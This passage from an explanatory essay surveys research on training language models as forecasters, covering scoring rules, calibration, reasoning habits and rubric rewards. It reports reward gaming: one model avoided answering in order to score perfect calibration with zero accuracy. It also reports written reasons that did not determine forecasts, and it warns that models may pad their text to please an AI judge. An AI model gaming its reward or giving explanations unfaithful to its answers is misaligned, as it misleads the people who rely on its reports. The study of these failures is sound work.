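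Chandak and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 for a right answer, which raises the average score for the 10% guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus does not depend on *q*, so the model still scores best by stating its true probability. A model rewarded only for right answers, with no penalty for misplaced confidence, scored below zero, which is worse than making no forecasts.

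*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows a more extreme case of a model avoiding guesses, this time when trained with the logarithmic score. On a toy task, the trained model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the Brier reward, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

In a backtest on 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, the larger model did clearly better. Chandak and colleagues also found that training on open questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions, so they included 2,000 yes/no questions in the training. Skill learned from one question format evidently does not transfer fully to another.

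### Calibration or better judgment

Comparing the scoring rules makes it possible to estimate how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from discrimination. With the Brier reward, the calibration error of gpt-oss-120b fell by about half, from 0.110 to 0.057. Discrimination, measured as the chance that the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, rose only slightly, from 72.5% to 75.1%.

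The untrained model's calibration error of 0.110 implies that miscalibration contributed at least 0.012 to its Brier score, more than half of the 0.021 that training removed. Platt scaling might therefore have achieved much of the gain, though not the improvement in discrimination. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often, as they should when only about 28% of the events happen.

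The supply-chain improvement can be split in a similar way. Training improved the Brier score by 0.064, but about three quarters of this gain only brought the model level with a forecaster who always predicts 15%, the rate at which events happened in the training data. The remaining quarter came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Among the tenth of questions to which each model gave its highest probabilities, the event happened in 16 of 46 cases for the trained model, 6 of 46 for the untrained model and 4 of 46 for GPT-5.

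In most of these studies the model reads articles that another program has selected, so training can't improve its research. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model that runs its own searches. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its average number of searches per question also fell, from 3.8 to 2.25, mainly because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing useful. A hedgehog would also stop searching early, so the drop in searches is ambiguous by itself, but the better calibration suggests that searching less did little harm to the model's forecasts.

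Training does not improve every habit. Chandak and colleagues tested their model before and after training, using consistency checks from Paleka and colleagues. According to the detailed figures in their appendix, contradictions fell by 15% overall, but those between the model's forecasts for an event and for its opposite rose by 46%. One possible reason is that most of the model's answers to open questions are wrong, so training teaches it to state low probabilities. If it carries this habit over to yes/no questions, it will give too little probability to both the event and its opposite, as PaLM 2 did.

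### Reasoning before and after training

The supply-chain study also looked for changes in the written reasoning. A language model read each answer and marked which of six habits were present. The forecasting instructions were the same before and after training and did not mention these habits.

| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a base rate | 9% | 50% |
| Treats the question statistically | 48% | 100% |
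| Uses an explicit forecasting model | 25% | 96% |
| Links evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |
| Combines several factors into a probability | 94% | 100% |
| Revises an intermediate estimate | 33% | 100% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the model came to reason much more like a fox without being told to. Tetlock's foxes used base rates and revised their estimates, and the model learned to do both because doing so improved its score. But the researchers acknowledge that the evaluator checked only whether a habit appeared, so a wrong base rate counted as much as a right one.

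In one published example, the index for "residues and waste" had just risen by 0.28, and the models were asked whether it would rise by more than 0.46 the next month, which is one standard deviation of its past changes. The untrained model called this a large jump and gave a 20% chance. The trained model calculated a chance of about 35% if the next change were centred on the last one and about 16% if it were centred on zero. It settled on 25% to 30%, considered the news, and answered 30%.

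The second answer is easier to check and contains two competing estimates. But its final number is twice the 15% rate at which such jumps happened in the training data, and the cruder answer is closer to that rate. One question's outcome can't show which forecast is better, but a scorer looking for fox-like habits would prefer the trained model's answer.

All the questions in this study are also about a rise of more than one standard deviation, so the model may have learned one statistical method and applied it every time. That is efficient here, and it resembles how hedgehogs used one tool on many subjects. The developer who ran the 35-question tournament test similarly found that the trained model had learned to trust authoritative sources, which helped on some questions and hurt on others. Training reinforces whatever works on average across the training questions, so a narrow set of questions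 could easily produce a narrow forecaster.

OpenForecaster's explanations show a different change. On one question, the model became less attached to its first idea as training went on. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The untrained model answered South Korea with 85% confidence because one article mentioned such a tariff on Samsung phones. After 400 training steps, it still answered South Korea, but it listed other candidates and lowered its confidence to 60%. After 800 steps, it answered China with 30% confidence and named India, the correct answer, as another possible target.

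In another example, the explanation discusses which probability would earn the best Brier score and concludes that the model should be honest. Chandak and colleagues picked these examples. The model wrote the explanations as summaries after its reasoning, so they may omit what determined the probability. Sometimes the stated reasons clearly did not determine the answer. The trained model estimated that New York would certify its June 24 primary results within two to six weeks, then predicted August 15, more than seven weeks after the primary. The correct date was July 15.

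Training may even loosen the link between reasons and probability, because the reward doesn't measure it. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, 2026) reports that ordinary training corrupts the written reasoning. Singh's remedy, gradient masking, shields the reasoning from the updates, and the forecast still follows from it. The paper also reports that rewarding models with proper scores tends to worsen calibration in practice, contrary to Lightning Rod's results. The settings differ, and the details of the algorithm matter, as the effect of dividing by the standard deviation shows.

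### Rewarding the reasoning directly

A developer could instead reward the reasoning, regardless of the outcome. A judge could mark down the 95% answer for relying on one idea even if the event happened, so the forecast would get no extra reward for being lucky. The judge could also score forecasts before the outcomes are known, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for them or risk leaking them to the model.

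Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3.6, a 35-billion-parameter model, in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Another language model, which does not know the outcomes, scores each stretch of research under five headings: the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probability, and the accuracy of the notes the model keeps. Each heading has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. The reward is the average, scaled from 0 to 1, but a stretch that contains a fatal error, such as an invented fact, gets −1.

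The researchers combined this reward with a harness in which the model periodically condenses its findings into a written belief state and clears everything else, much like Murphy's system. They taught the model to use the harness from examples before applying the reward. They tried two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The middle column gives the Brier score on a live test of 229 ForecastBench questions. The last column shows how much worse the model's Brier score was than the market price's on a live test of 126 Polymarket questions.

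| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Behind the market on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness, untrained | 0.198 | 0.087 |
| Simple harness, reasoning reward (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.104 |
| Simple harness, reasoning reward (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.028 |
| Belief-state harness, taught from examples | 0.192 | 0.028 |
| Belief-state harness, reasoning reward (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.012 |
| Belief-state harness, reasoning reward (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.026 |

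The best version beat GPT-5.5 and several much larger models that used the simple harness. But the same reward gave anything from a large gain to a slight loss, depending on the harness and the algorithm, so a single good run is weak evidence. The gain came more from better probabilities than from favoring the right side more often. On Polymarket, the best version favored the right side on 97 of the 126 questions, compared with 98 before the reward. Its most confident forecasts became very reliable, and all 26 of those above 90% were right. Chai and colleagues did not train any version on outcomes, so the experiment can't show which reward works better.

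Their argument for the method is also weaker than it looks. They examined 150 research runs on 30 live questions and found that runs with reasoning errors reached the right answer about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes are too noisy to teach good reasoning. But if those errors made forecasts worse, the flawed runs should have been right less often on average, so the finding could equally mean that the errors did not matter much. With only 30 questions, the result could also be due to chance.

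The greater danger is that the model learns to write like a fox without reasoning like one. A judge that reads only the text will reward a "however" that doesn't affect the forecast, and training is very effective at producing whatever a judge rewards. Chai and colleagues' models wrote 14% and 24% more text after the training, which could be extra thought or padding. Human judges would probably reward length even more, since the Good Judgment Project's raters preferred long rationales, though these were no more accurate.

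A model used as a judge may also be unable to tell good forecasts from bad ones. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to pick the best of ten forecasts, it did about as well as picking at random. This may be because, as *Future-as-Label* argues, a judge re-reads the information the forecaster already had and may share its biases, while an outcome adds new information. *FutureWorld* (2026) raises a related objection, that rewarding reasoning only indirectly rewards accuracy. Its own system rewards a model that can search based on the outcomes of live questions, which makes the reward direct but again noisy and delayed.

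Explanation Quality Markers have the same limits when used as a reward. Karvetski and colleagues' scores are better at finding weak forecasters than strong ones, so a model trained to raise them would soon reach the point where a higher score no longer means a better forecast. The markers would probably work better as a penalty for clear faults, such as invented facts or a probability that contradicts the reasons, with outcomes used to choose among the remaining forecasts.
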